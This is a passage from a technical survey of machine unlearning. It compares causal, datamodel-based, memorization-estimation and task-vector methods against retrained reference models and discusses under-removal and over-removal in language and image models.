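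The version with one stand-in matched the retrained model better than the version with 20. The test uses a ratio that compares the probabilities of false answers with the probability of the true one. Averaging over 20 stand-ins pushes this ratio towards 1, where true and false answers are equally probable. The retrained model has more extreme ratios, because a model with no training data about an author still gives some answers a higher probability than others.

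A developer therefore has to choose between using twenty stand-ins, which gives a model that more often answers that it doesn't know, and using one, which gives a model more like the retrained one, including its tendency to make things up. The formula is an average over the whole population. On this benchmark, following it more closely moves the result further from retraining, so the formula and retraining have different targets.

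### An intervention on the prompt

The graph with E, X and Y contains neither the forgotten data F nor the model's parameters. Its do-operator sets the prompt in an imagined world where Wattenbach's life could have gone differently, whereas retraining sets the training data in the actual world. Although it is the language model that has to forget, Liu and colleagues note that their graph describes how text arises rather than a language model's output distribution.

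The derivation therefore justifies a target for the outputs but does not show whether reaching that target removes the effect of F. Training stops when the outputs match the target, but the facts about Wattenbach could still be in the parameters. The survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) also warns that deleting a training record and suppressing an answer can have different outcomes.

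In one variant of the method, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 write fictitious biographies of the people in question and trained the model on these instead of the real pages. The model forgot the true facts nearly as well, which illustrates how loosely the method depends on F. This helps privacy, because nobody needs to handle the true facts again. It also suggests that the training teaches the model a general way of responding to a name more than it removes what the model learned from particular documents.

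Some evidence suggests that the forgetting doesn't depend only on how a question is worded. The score for forgetting barely changed when Liu and colleagues asked in Spanish or French, and it didn't fall when they used aliases for the nine people who had one. A stronger attack, which adds optimised inputs after the question, lowered the score from 86 to 76.

Sun, Manakul and colleagues (2025) report less favourable results in *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation*, where they trained Llama-3.1-8B with their implementation of the single stand-in version. The trained model confidently gave New York City as the birthplace of Benedetto Varchi, an Italian humanist on the WPU list. It also described Rantzau as a small village in the state of New York, although targeted unlearning should protect facts about Rantzau. Sun and colleagues argue that such training adds false links beside the true one without removing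 it. They report that similar methods often fail on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, where the true answer is shown. They did not test the averaged version, which might do better because its probabilities are flatter.

Methods other than name replacement have the same problem. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) examined six common methods on three models and recovered much of the "forgotten" knowledge by emphasising keywords in the prompt. Since this didn't change the parameters, they must still have contained that knowledge.

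### Cutting the edges from F

*Reasoning models* write out a chain of intermediate steps before they answer, and a forgotten fact can leak there even if the final answer hides it. Li, Chen and Ding (2026), in *CiPO*, extend the causal approach to these models. Their graph has the question Q, the reasoning trace C, the answer A and the forget set F, which affects both C and A. Unlike the graph with E, it includes the forgotten data. They write the goal as

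```
P( C, A  |  Q = q,  do(F → {C, A}) )
```

and explain that this do-operator cuts the edges from F to the trace and the answer.

The notation is not standard, and it omits the value used in the intervention. A standard intervention specifies a value, as in Zhang and colleagues' do(H := H_r), and an edge intervention also needs one to define a distribution. The obvious choice is an empty forget set. Since F acts only on C and A here, cutting both edges and supplying an empty set has the same effect as do(F = ∅), which is retraining.

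Li and colleagues instead interpret the intervention as a requirement that the output be independent of F given the question. This is weaker than retrain equivalence because a blank model also meets it, so the method needs a separate loss on R to keep the model useful.

Their training examples don't quite meet the requirement either. CiPO prompts the original model to change the facts in the correct answer, and then to write a chain of reasoning that leads to the new answer. Li and colleagues call the result independent of F, but the original model has learned F, and avoiding the true answer requires knowing it. CaMU had the same problem because its labels could be anything except the right one, whereas a model that had never seen F would sometimes guess correctly.

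After a short warm-up on the false answers, CiPO trains in rounds. In each round, the current model answers the forget-set questions, and training then makes the false answer and its reasoning more likely than the answer the model just gave. If the model leaks forget-set knowledge in a new way after one round, the next round trains against it. Unlearning got substantially worse when Li and colleagues used a fixed set of the model's answers instead.

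CiPO was tested on R-TOFU, a version of TOFU with reasoning traces. Its main strength is that the model can still reason. After unlearning 10% of the data, the model solved 58.8% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, compared with 61.7% before. NPO and three methods that train the model to answer "I don't know" reduced this to zero. The closest competitor, R²MU, scrambles the model's internal representation of the traces. The model still solved 56.6% of the problems after R²MU, which also removed more from the traces than CiPO did, with a score of 0.57 against 0.45.

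In a test with real people, accuracy fell from 80% to 32% on the forgotten questions and rose from 79% to 81% on the retained ones. The leakage score for the reasoning traces fell from 0.79 to 0.44. These are clear improvements, but they don't support the abstract's claim that CiPO completely removes the knowledge from the traces and answers. Neither experiment includes a retrained model, so we can't tell how much of the remaining accuracy is leakage and how much is guessing.

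### A list of facts as a mediator

*Decouple to Forget* (Cong, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses the idea of a mediator. An answer about an author may contain one sensitive detail, such as her parents' occupations, among harmless sentences about her work. Suppressing the whole answer also removes the harmless sentences, while suppressing particular words may leave the model able to state the fact in other words.

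The D2F method extracts a list of simple facts from the correct answer and calls this list the mediator M. It deletes the smallest set of facts whose removal makes an automatic checker classify the answer as disclosing nothing sensitive, and has a language model write a new answer from the remaining facts. It then trains the model to prefer the new answer to the original. Only sensitive facts that the answer introduces count as disclosures, so details the user has already mentioned may stay.

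In the paper's diagram, the question and the sensitive information affect the answer through M, and the sensitive information also affects it directly. A mediator lies between a cause and its effect, but D2F computes M by summarising the finished answer as a list. There is no evidence that the model uses such a list when it writes, and deleting an entry changes a training example rather than a step in the model's processing. Cong and colleagues describe the mediator as a design principle and do not claim that it recovers the model's causal structure.

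In a control experiment, Cong and colleagues tested whether the list of facts is nonetheless useful. They trained another model in the same way, except that the preferred answers were the originals with the sensitive words blanked out. On TOFU, this model forgot 81% of the targeted knowledge and kept 86% of the rest, whereas D2F forgot 89% and kept 92%. Rewriting the answers evidently works better than blanking out words. Showing that the list itself helps would also require a model trained on answers rewritten fluently without such a list.

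D2F also tolerates some checker errors. When the experimenters reversed a random 20% of the checker's decisions, the share of knowledge forgotten fell from 89% to 80%, and retention hardly changed. But these scores don't show that the influence of F is gone, because they measure disclosure under a chosen policy and the comparison doesn't include a retrained model.

### The cost of training on invented facts

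Name replacement with one stand-in and CiPO both teach the model false information. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the side effects of such training in *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning*. They compared seven methods on RWKU, a benchmark with 200 famous people as targets. Two methods suppress the original text, two train the model to refuse, and three train it on invented facts. The paper uses "counterfactual" to mean false, without reference to a causal model.

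Their main measure, the *retain cost*, is the loss of accuracy on unrelated questions divided by the loss of accuracy on the forgotten ones. At a retain cost of 1, accuracy falls equally on both. They also used HaluEval, a general benchmark unrelated to the targets, to measure how often the models avoided hallucination (inventing content).

| | Retain cost, Llama-3-8B | Retain cost, Mistral-7B | No hallucination, Llama-3-8B | No hallucination, Mistral-7B |
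|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original model** | – | – | 71% | 82% |
| **Gradient ascent** | 0.28 | 0.45 | 66% | 77% |
| **NPO** | 0.33 | 0.51 | 66% | 80% |
| **Refusal, fine-tuning** | 0.44 | 0.50 | 85% | 76% |
| **Refusal, preference training** | 0.54 | 0.58 | 92% | 72% |
| **Invented facts, fine-tuning** | 1.30 | 1.60 | 38% | 71% |
| **Invented facts, preference training** | 0.92 | 0.91 | 45% | 34% |
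| **Several invented answers (AltPO)** | 0.61 | 0.71 | 45% | 57% |

All three methods that use invented facts have a higher retain cost than the other four, on both models. Hallucination increases sharply on Llama. The increase is less uniform on Mistral, where one of the refusal methods does about as badly as fine-tuning on invented facts. Refusal probably scores well on Llama only because a model that declines to answer can't invent anything.

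Ye and colleagues attribute the loss of retained knowledge to contradictions among the invented facts. Many procedures generate each false passage separately, so one may have Stephen King born in Beijing and another in Tokyo. The researchers computed each passage's gradient, the direction in which training on it moves the parameters. Fewer than 10% of pairs of true passages had opposing gradients, compared with nearly half of pairs of invented ones. When they instead created one consistent false biography per person, generated 500 passages from it and discarded any that deviated, almost no pairs had opposing gradients.

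Consistency improved the outcome less than it improved the gradients. As the share of consistent passages rose from 0% to 100%, accuracy on the forgotten questions fell from 49% to 38%, while accuracy on the others stayed near 57%. The original model scored about 92% on both, so the retain cost fell from roughly 0.80 to 0.65. That is still about twice the retain cost of gradient ascent, so contradictions explain only part of the damage. Ye and colleagues also conclude that even a small share of contradictory passages spoils the result. However, the retain cost is about 0.69 when a tenth of the passages are contradictory, which suggests a more gradual effect.

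None of the causal methods was among the seven, so the harms may differ for them. D2F omits facts rather than inventing them, which should limit the harm. CiPO seems more at risk because it trains on a fixed false answer to each question, and its experiments don't test for hallucination on unrelated subjects.

The averaged version of name replacement is harder to classify. Its 20 stand-ins have deliberately contradictory life stories, but the method combines them into a single set of probabilities before training. The model therefore has one target at each point in the text, and that target represents uncertainty rather than a particular falsehood. This should avoid much of the conflict between gradients. The most similar method in the table is AltPO, which uses several false answers per question to make the model less certain. Of the three methods that use invented facts, AltPO reduced performance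 on retained data the least, but hallucination on unrelated subjects still rose sharply on both models.

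## Estimating what removing data would do

Another line of work compares models trained with certain data to models trained without it. Its only causal assumption is that the training set affects the model, so it doesn't need a causal graph of how pictures or texts arise. Since nobody can retrain for every possible deletion, researchers use the models they have to estimate how the others would behave.

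### How examples affect themselves and each other

The memorization score covers only an example's effect on the prediction of its own label. *Cross-influence* is its effect on the prediction for a different example. For a training set D, Triantafillou and colleagues define the cross-influence of example i on example j as

```
cross-influence of i on j  =  P(model trained on D gives j its label)
                            − P(model trained on D without i gives j its label)
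```

The probabilities are over the randomness of training, and setting j = i gives the memorization score. The cat picture labelled "chair" may have a negative cross-influence on pictures of similar cats. Retrain equivalence requires removing both memorization and cross-influence, but testing only the forgotten examples can miss their cross-influence on other examples.

Measuring either quantity directly takes many training runs for each example. One alternative is to estimate it from the course of a single run. Another is to train models on random subsets of the data and fit a formula to the results.

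### Memorization from a single training run

Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, use the first approach for language models, which are usually trained on each text only once. They measure how well the model predicts a text by the log of the probability it gives the text. The memorization of a text at some point in training is this value minus the value the model would have reached without training on the text. The second value is counterfactual, so they estimate it with *difference-in-differences*, a method from economics.

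The method compares a batch of training texts with held-out texts that the model never trains on. It takes the change in the model's score for the batch, from just before training on it to some later checkpoint (a saved copy of the model), and subtracts the change for the held-out texts over the same period. An example with invented numbers:

| | Before the batch | Later checkpoint | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
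| **Texts in the batch** | −5,100 | −5,060 | +40 |
| **Held-out texts** | −5,000 | −4,970 | +30 |

The model improved by 30 points on texts it had never read, so only 10 of the 40 points it gained on the batch count as memorization. The batch texts were harder to predict from the start, so comparing the two groups only at the later checkpoint would give −90, as if training on the batch had made the model worse at predicting it. Subtracting one group's improvement from the other's removes this initial difference.

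The calculation is valid if, without training on the batch, the model's score for it would have changed by the same amount, on average, as its score for the held-out texts. This is the *parallel-trends* assumption, and it allows the two groups to differ in difficulty. Shuffling the training data makes the assumption plausible, but it could still fail if, for example, later batches contained many near-copies of the held-out texts and few of the texts in the batch.

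Training on a batch teaches the model some general English, which also helps it predict the held-out texts. The subtraction removes this shared gain, so the estimate is close to the average effect of training on a text on how well the model predicts that same text, with the rest of the batch still in training. Deleting the whole batch would also remove each text's effect on how well the model predicts the others, which this method doesn't measure.

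Lesci and colleagues applied the method to Pythia, a family of eight public language models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They didn't need to train any models, because Pythia's developers had published the training data and a checkpoint for every 1,000 training steps. They treated all batches between two checkpoints as one group, and scored 14,300 training sequences and 2,000 held-out ones at 96 checkpoints, up to the end of the first pass through the data.

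Larger models memorized more and retained what they memorized longer. The smallest model showed no memorization beyond the checkpoint right after the batch. In the others, memorization faded, then levelled off after about 25,000 steps. The models' memorization profiles were similar enough that the 410-million-parameter model's profile predicted the largest model's well.

Position in the training data mattered too. The immediate effect of a batch was stronger early in training, but at the end of the first pass, memorization was strongest for the most recent batches. For many earlier batches, the remaining effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Lesci and colleagues suggest that the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, explains both findings. Large steps fit the current batch closely and overwrite what came before, while the small steps near the end do less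 of both. This is plausible, but the learning rate in Pythia falls as training proceeds, so we can't tell from these models whether a text stays memorized because it came late or because the steps were small. Pythia's developers had found no effect of position on memorization. Lesci and colleagues suspect that the two studies disagree because they used different measures and statistics.

If an early batch no longer affects the model, deleting it may require almost no change to the model. But an average over a batch can hide a few texts that the model memorized strongly, and a person who asks for deletion cares about one text. The memorization score applies to single examples, but it averages over many training runs and so describes a training procedure. Lesci and colleagues describe one particular model, but they average over texts.

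Their analysis also clarifies a common test that checks whether a model can complete a training text word for word from its opening. Counting every success as memorization assumes that a model never trained on the text would fail. This assumption is reasonable for a long, complicated passage, which a model would not produce by chance, but not for a short or predictable one. Leakage scores such as CiPO's rely on the same assumption.

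### Randomizing what enters training

Someone who controls the training run can replace the parallel-trends assumption with randomization. In *Hubble* (2025), Wei, Godbole and colleagues trained pairs of language models with 1 or 8 billion parameters. One model in each pair was trained on a large collection of English text, and the other on the same collection with randomly chosen book passages, biographies and test questions inserted. Because the choice was random, a systematic difference between inserted and omitted texts is an effect of training on them. The models memorized a text better when it made up a larger share of the data, and they could forget texts that appeared only early in training, which agrees with the result on Pythia. The model without insertions also provides the reference that unlearning experiments on pretraining data usually lack.

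Randomization can also cover a whole training set. In *Attribute-to-Delete*, Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024) trained 20,000 image classifiers, each on a random half of the data, to estimate how every image affects the predictions for others. They then used these estimates for unlearning.

Georgiev and colleagues start from what they call the missing-targets problem. Gradient ascent raises the loss on each forgotten picture and should stop when the loss reaches the value it would have under a retrained model, but that value is unknown and differs from picture to picture. When they ran SCRUB, pictures reached their targets at different times and then overshot them, so no single stopping point was right for all of them.

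A *datamodel* supplies the missing targets. It predicts a model's output for a picture x from the list of examples in the training set:

```
predicted output for x  =  β_0(x)  +  sum of β_i(x) over all training examples i
```

The coefficient β_i(x) estimates how much the output for x changes when example i is in the training data. Where i is x itself, the coefficient plays the part of a memorization score, and otherwise it measures cross-influence. The method, datamodel matching, works in three steps:

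1. Train many models on random halves of the data and record their outputs. For each picture x, fit the coefficients by a regression that sets most of them to zero.
2. Predict the retrained model's output for x by taking the original model's output and subtracting β_i(x) for every i in the forgotten data F.
3. Fine-tune the original model until its outputs match these predictions on F and on a sample of the retained data R.

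The first step randomly decides whether each picture enters each training set, so no confounder can link a picture's presence to the outputs, and the coefficient estimates an average causal effect. The third step changes the parameters directly, as other approximate methods do, but unlike CaMU's losses, it has an explicit target that comes from interventions on the training data.

### Why the targets must cover the forgotten data

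Georgiev and colleagues first tested the fine-tuning step alone, using the true outputs of retrained models as targets. It came close to retraining with less than 5% of the compute. Training a new model from scratch on R took more than 60% of a full run to match fine-tuning on the forgotten pictures. A sample of R equal to about 4% of the training data was enough to guide the model on most other retained pictures.

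A small mathematical example shows what the targets on F contribute. The researchers fitted a linear model to 100 random points in 400 dimensions, with a penalty λ on large parameters, and then removed five points. Training on R alone does reach the right answer in this setting, but slowly. Each step with learning rate η leaves an error, and in any direction that no retained point touches, the error after t steps is

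```
(1 − 2ηλ)^t  ×  original error
```

With a small λ this hardly shrinks, and almost all of the necessary change lay in such directions. Matching the retrained model's outputs on R alone made no visible progress either. Matching them on F and R together converged quickly, whereas gradient ascent on F with descent on R made rapid progress at first and then diverged. (With a very large λ, training on R became slightly faster than matching, as long as each step used all the data.)

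This helps explain why fine-tuning on R often leaves the effect of F in place. The original and retrained models may agree almost completely on R, in which case the retained examples contain little information about how the original model has to change.

### How close datamodel matching comes to retraining

The main experiments used CIFAR-10 and Living-17, a subset of ImageNet with 17 classes of animals. Some forget sets were random. Others were groups of related pictures, such as dogs facing the same way, and these more closely resemble real requests to remove data.

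For each picture, Georgiev and colleagues compared 100 unlearned models with 100 retrained ones. They recorded each model's margin, which measures how strongly its output favors the correct class, and computed how much the two distributions of margins differed. This test is much stricter than comparing average accuracies, and it detects over-removal as well as under-removal. The attack used by Hayes and colleagues misses some over-removal, because gradient ascent could get a nearly perfect score on it by lowering accuracy on new pictures by about 20%.

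By the stricter measure, datamodel matching came closer to retraining than any earlier method in the comparison, with a similar amount of fine-tuning. It didn't reduce accuracy on retained or new pictures. The earlier methods often did worse than leaving the original model unchanged, even though the researchers tuned them separately for each forget set and kept the best result.

The largest remaining mismatch was on R. Georgiev and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning is "reversing the overfitting" from the original training. A model normally fits its training pictures more closely than new ones, and a retrained model would fit R this way too. Fine-tuning on a small sample can loosen the model's fit to the other retained pictures without making it misclassify any of them. If this explanation is right, the unlearned model has lost part of what it learned about the retained pictures by training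 on them. Comparing accuracies would not reveal this over-removal.

The reported compute excludes the compute used to estimate the datamodels, which Georgiev and colleagues treat as a one-time step shared across many requests. They found that 1,000 models, rather than 20,000, were enough for effective unlearning. If training on half the data takes half as long, training even 1,000 models takes as much compute as about 500 retrainings, so the method saves compute only after hundreds of deletions. The experiments cover only single requests, and Georgiev and colleagues note that the datamodels may need recalibrating after too many updates.

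A faster estimator called TRAK, which approximates the coefficients from the gradients of a few hundred saved models, used a thousandth of the compute. It predicted the results of retraining less accurately, but unlearning with it still beat the earlier methods. Even the estimators of this kind that need the least compute use roughly as much as training the original model. Predicting a score for every class would also take a lot of compute for a language model, which chooses among tens of thousands of tokens.

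### When the effects do not add up

A datamodel is additive, so each example contributes the same amount whatever else is in the training set. By interactions between examples, Georgiev and colleagues mean cross-influence. Their formula has no term for interaction in the sense used here, where the effect of F depends on whether R is present. In the four-cell cat example, averaging the effect of F over training sets with and without R gives 0.35. Subtracting this from 0.90 predicts 0.55 for the retrained model, but the correct value is 0.70.

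This matters, for example, when the data contains two near-identical pictures of an animal. Suppose a model recognises the animal with probability 0.9 if at least one of the pictures is in its training data, and 0.5 otherwise. When models are trained on random halves of the data, adding one picture helps only if the other is absent, which happens about half the time. Each picture's coefficient is therefore about 0.2, half of the 0.4 gain.

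| Pictures removed | True result | Datamodel's prediction | Prediction from separate removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Neither** | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| **One** | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| **Both** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The last column adds up the effects of removing each picture alone from the full data. Both effects are zero, so the sum misses the loss when both pictures are removed. The datamodel predicts that loss correctly, but it overstates the loss when one picture is in F and its near-copy is in R. An additive predictor is therefore least accurate when a request splits a group of similar examples between the two sets.

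Georgiev and colleagues' predictions improved slightly when they multiplied all the coefficients by about 0.9. This is consistent with an example mattering less in the full data than in a random half, where fewer similar examples can replace it, though the improvement may have other causes.

They also tried using only each example's effect on itself, its memorization score. For random forget sets this worked as well as the full datamodel, since two random pictures are usually unrelated. For groups of related pictures the predictions were clearly worse, and rescaling did not fix them. Memorization scores alone are therefore a poor way to predict the effects of the removal requests people are likely to make.

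### When the retained data cover for the forgotten data

In the extreme case, a model can learn from R everything that it would learn from F. In *Challenging Forgets*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024) searched for such forget sets. Their algorithm gives every training picture a weight, then alternates between unlearning the pictures with high weights and shifting weight towards pictures that the unlearned model still classifies well. The pictures with the highest weights form the final forget set.

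The table shows the percentage of forgotten pictures that a retrained model misclassified after the removal of a tenth of the training data.

| | Random forget set | Selected forget set |
|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10, ResNet-50** | 5.56 | 0.00 |
| **CIFAR-10, ResNet-18** | 5.28 | 0.00 |
| **CIFAR-100, ResNet-18** | 25.06 | 0.13 |
| **Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18** | 36.40 | 0.78 |

On CIFAR-10, 5,000 images could be removed from the training set without causing any errors on those images. With ResNet-18, the same was true of 10,000. Accuracy on new images hardly changed, and in most cases it was slightly higher than after removing images at random.

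Fan and colleagues hypothesise that the selected pictures are redundant because they correlate strongly with the ones that remain. To test this, they trained models only on the remaining pictures, and these did about as well as models trained on subsets chosen by leading methods for picking the most informative data. In a collection of celebrity faces labelled by hair colour, a large share of the selected pictures showed blonde women, a combination that is common there and easy to learn.

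The paper calls these the worst-case forget sets, whose influence is hardest to erase. This description is misleading under retrain equivalence. If a model trained without the pictures classifies all of them correctly, then by this measure they had almost no influence to erase, and the unchanged original model would pass. For example, a method that fine-tunes only the last layer differed from retraining by 4.36 percentage points on a random tenth of CIFAR-10 but by only 0.08 on the selected tenth, averaged over four measures. The difference was smaller because retraining without the selected tenth produced a model closer to the original, not because the method unlearned better.

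The selected sets are, however, a good test for over-removal. Methods that train the model towards wrong labels did badly on them. One such method, which pushes forgotten pictures into the nearest other class, misclassified about 30% of the selected pictures, and its accuracy on new pictures fell to 72%, compared with 95% after retraining. CaMU also risks over-removal because it uses random labels.

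The membership inference attack in these experiments also did poorly. It classified all the selected pictures as training data for the retrained ResNet-50, which was not trained on them, and made the same mistake for 88% of the random ones. Neither this attack nor accuracy can establish that the effect of F is exactly zero. The retrained model may be less confident about some of the pictures, and comparing margins one picture at a time could show this.

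### Unlearning as a substitute for retraining

*GUDA* (Murata, Takida and colleagues, 2026) uses unlearning to estimate the effects of data, the reverse of datamodel matching, which uses such estimates to unlearn. The aim is to find which group of training pictures, such as an artistic style, contributed most to an image that a model has generated. This could matter for copyright or for paying artists. The direct method is to retrain the model once without each group, which takes a great deal of computation when there are many groups. GUDA instead unlearns each group from the original model.

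The experiments use diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise in many small steps. For a generated image x, the influence of group k is

```
ELBO(x; original model)  −  ELBO(x; model without group k)
```

The ELBO is a lower bound on the log-probability that a model assigns to an image, and it is easier to compute than the probability itself. If the ELBO is much higher with a group in the training data than without it, the model fits the image much better when trained on that group. Murata and colleagues call this difference counterfactual only in the sense that it compares models trained with and without a group, and they make no claim about a structural causal model.

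GUDA unlearns a group by adding noise to its pictures and training the model to turn them into similar retained pictures. The exact form of this training objective is mathematically equivalent to training on R alone. The practical version drops a correction factor and considers only the ten nearest retained pictures. It also trains the model to imitate the original model on R, which can preserve some of the effect of F, as in CaMU. Murata and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the result differ from exact retraining, and they have no bound on the total error.

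This is circular, because unlearning counts as successful if it reproduces the retrained model, and GUDA uses unlearning to estimate what the retrained model would do. If the unlearning is poor, the influence scores will be wrong, and readers will not be able to tell from the scores alone.

Murata and colleagues avoided this circularity by retraining models in cases small enough to allow it. For CIFAR-10, they trained ten reference models from scratch, each without one of the ten classes. The original model skipped one random class in every pass, so that all the models received about the same number of updates. They then generated 2,048 images and ranked the classes by their influence on each image.

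| | Same top class as retraining | Rank correlation | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GUDA** | 72.7% | 0.265 | 2.0 |
| **GUDA with another unlearning method (ESD)** | 61.9% | 0.241 | 1.6 |
| **Gradient-based attribution (DAS)** | 71.6% | 0.267 | 35.4 |
| **Visual similarity** | 66.2% | 0.246 | under 0.1 |
| **Retraining** | – | – | 207.8 |

GUDA identifies the most influential class far more often than the 10% expected from guessing, using about a hundredth of the computation needed for retraining. But its scores correlate only weakly with those from retraining across all ten classes. The best gradient-based method is about equally accurate, so GUDA's advantage over it is mainly speed. The choice of unlearning method also affects the results a great deal. With ESD, which was designed to erase concepts, the scores agree with retraining less often than a simple measure of visual similarity does.

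The retrained models are themselves an uncertain reference. Murata and colleagues trained only one model per class, so they could not measure how often the results would change with different random seeds. They checked the ELBO against direct estimates of the log-probability, and for the retrained models, the two measures gave the same top class for 68% of the images. With the direct estimates as the reference, GUDA's agreement fell to 64.5%, still the highest of the methods.

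A second experiment used Stable Diffusion 1.5, a public image generator, fine-tuned on pictures in 60 styles. From 16 candidate styles, GUDA picked the same top style as the reference for 45.6% of the images, compared with 33.8% for visual similarity. Each reference model started from the public version of Stable Diffusion and was fine-tuned on 59 of the 60 styles. The public version was almost certainly trained on Cubist pictures, so a reference "without Cubism" excludes only the Cubist pictures in the fine-tuning data. The experiment therefore tests whether GUDA can reproduce the effect of removing fine-tuning data, not of removing everything the generator learned about a style.

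Both checks test the ranking of groups, which can be right even if every estimated effect is too large or too small. Dividing payments in proportion to the scores would also require accurate effect sizes. Interactions between groups would be a problem too, because two groups that teach the model the same thing may each seem to contribute nothing when removed alone. Murata and colleagues say that their scores need not add up, and they leave crediting combinations of groups for future work.

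## A controlled experiment with and without the forgotten facts

With small models and a handful of facts, researchers can retrain as often as they like instead of estimating the result. In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) teach language models two sets of invented facts, F and R, and then try to make the models unlearn F. As the retrained model, they use a *reference* model trained on the same stream of text with F left out.

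They used nine open models from five families, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters, and ran each with five random seeds, for a total of 45 cases. F and R each contain four facts. In each case they applied four or five unlearning methods at four settings per method, which produced 820 unlearned models in total.

### Why the models also learn R

Each fact links a made-up subject to an object. Training uses three phrasings of each fact, mixed with Wikipedia passages. It starts from the published version of the model, the *base model*, and takes 200 to 250 steps, with F before R.

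If the models had learned only F, unlearning would be trivial, because the base model, which has never seen F, would be the reference. Because the models learn R as well, going back to the base model would lose R too. Teaching F first also matters, because if R came first, a copy saved between the two sets would be the reference.

Yang and Yeung measure this with the model's loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct text. The unit is the *nat*, and each additional nat divides the probability by e, about 2.72. On R, the base model has a loss of 6.6 nats and the reference 2.4. The difference of 4.2 nats means the reference gives the correct text about 67 times as much probability as the base model does.

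### Four models from two sets of facts

Yang and Yeung also trained a model on F alone, so their design fills all four cells of the table from the cat example.

| | Without R | With R |
|---|---|---|
| **Without F** | Base model | Reference |
| **With F** | F-only model | Original model |

Statisticians call this layout a two-by-two *factorial experiment*. Zhao and Ding (2021), in *Regression-based causal inference with factorial experiments*, define the interaction in such an experiment as

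```
outcome with both  −  outcome with F only  −  outcome with R only  +  outcome with neither
```

This is the same quantity as the interaction in the cat example.

The F-only model is there for the sake of one unlearning method, *task-vector negation*. A task vector is the change that training makes to a model's parameters. Negation measures this change for F and subtracts it from the original model:

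```
unlearned model  =  original  −  c · (F-only − base)
```

Yang and Yeung tried values of c from 0.5 to 2. With c = 1, the unlearned model differs from the reference by

```
original  −  F-only  −  reference  +  base
```

which is Zhao and Ding's interaction, calculated on the parameters. Negation therefore subtracts the effect that F has without R. If the interaction is zero, the result is exactly the reference. If it isn't, negation makes the same mistake as subtracting 0.50 instead of 0.20 in the cat example. Another value of c won't generally fix this, because c changes how far the parameters move and leaves the direction alone.

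The condition also follows from the order of the facts. F came first, so the F-only model is in effect a halfway point of the original run. Negation with c = 1 takes the changes from the subsequent training on R and applies them to the base model. This is correct only if training on R would have changed the base model in the same way.

It might not, because the facts in F and R presumably share sentence patterns, and the models were trained on Wikipedia passages along with both. A model trained on either set will pick up some general habits from this material, so both the F-only task vector and the reference contain them. Subtracting the vector then removes habits that the model would have learned from R anyway, which is over-removal. Yang and Yeung had all the models they needed to calculate the interaction, but they don't report it.

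Another study suggests that overlap makes negation remove too much. In *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on three novels together, then subtracted a task vector obtained from the first Harry Potter book alone. The model's ability to reproduce that book fell by 37%, compared with 35% for the second Harry Potter book and 15% for *Pride and Prejudice*. The loss on the second book looks like over-removal because it is almost as large as the loss on the target, but without a retrained model, one can't say how much of it is correct.

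Li and colleagues also prove, for a simplified one-layer model, that negation works when two tasks are unrelated or contradict each other, and becomes harder as the tasks become more alike. They count negation as successful when the model does badly on the forgotten task, which is a different standard from retrain equivalence. In one experiment with coloured digits, the best setting for two similar tasks was to leave out the second task's vector, and the model still got about 90% of the second task right. They count this as poor unlearning, but it is the correct outcome under retrain equivalence, because a model that had learned only the first task would do just as well on the second.

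Other papers study the angle between task vectors. *Task Vector Bases* (2025) proves that negation does little harm to other tasks if the vectors are nearly orthogonal (at right angles). *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) finds that ordinary training often gives correlated vectors, and adds a term to the loss that pushes them towards right angles. In one large image model, subtracting the resulting vector lowered accuracy on the target task by a further 10 percentage points. Orthogonality probably helps, but it doesn't guarantee a zero interaction, because the angle is measured between two changes that both start from the base model, whereas the interaction depends on whether learning F first changes how the model learns R.

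### Restoring earlier answers or suppressing them

Yang and Yeung sort their methods into *restoration* and *suppression*. Restoration methods are meant to bring back the model's earlier behaviour on F. One is negation. Another, KL-reversion, trains the model to answer as the base model does on F and as the original model does on R. A third method has the same two goals but can only switch off selected weights in one type of layer, so it works only in models that have such layers. The suppression methods are gradient ascent and NPO, both with an added loss that protects R.

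They first compared each unlearned model with the reference on the phrasings used in training. At similar levels of forgetting, the restoration methods were about 2 to 4 nats from the reference, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, and the suppression methods were about 5 to 7. Trying 32 settings for the suppression methods didn't close the gap.

Suppression missed the reference on both sets of facts. It raised the loss on F far above the reference's and lowered the loss on R almost to zero, well below the reference's, so the models predicted the retained facts better than they would have after retraining. The protective loss presumably kept training the models on the same four facts while the other loss suppressed F. These models would have scored extremely well on a measure that only rewards high loss on F and low loss on R.

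The same ordering appeared on TOFU, a benchmark about fictional authors that has an official retrained model. KL-reversion came within about 0.1 of that model, and the suppression methods came within 0.7 to 1.2.

This comparison favors KL-reversion, though. Its training target combines the base model on F with the original model on R, which should be close to the reference when the facts are invented and unrelated. The method therefore trains on nearly the same quantity that the comparison measures, using the same phrasings.

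### What new phrasings reveal

The study's main finding comes from testing F with paraphrases that appeared in neither the original training nor the unlearning. Yang and Yeung measured the loss on these paraphrases for the unlearned models that looked adequate on the trained phrasings. On average, it was 2.82 nats below the level for facts that a model has never learned (95% confidence interval 2.48 to 3.16).

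A difference of 2.82 nats is a factor of about 17 in probability. These models had plainly kept much of F, even though they matched the reference on the particular sentences in the evaluation.

*Position* (2026), a paper on the overuse of the word "unlearning" for language models, recommends using a model trained without F as the reference for judging every claim of unlearning. Yang and Yeung's result supports that advice but shows that a reference isn't sufficient, because two models can agree on one set of questions and disagree on another set about the same facts. The choice of questions therefore matters as much as the choice of reference.

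The paraphrases also divide the methods differently. KL-reversion, gradient ascent and NPO, which minimise a loss on particular sentences, tended towards under-removal. They mostly suppressed F in those sentences alone, and between 77% and 87% of their models failed a test for remaining knowledge of F (described below). The weight-based methods, negation and switching off weights, carried the forgetting over to new phrasings but tended towards over-removal, damaging R.

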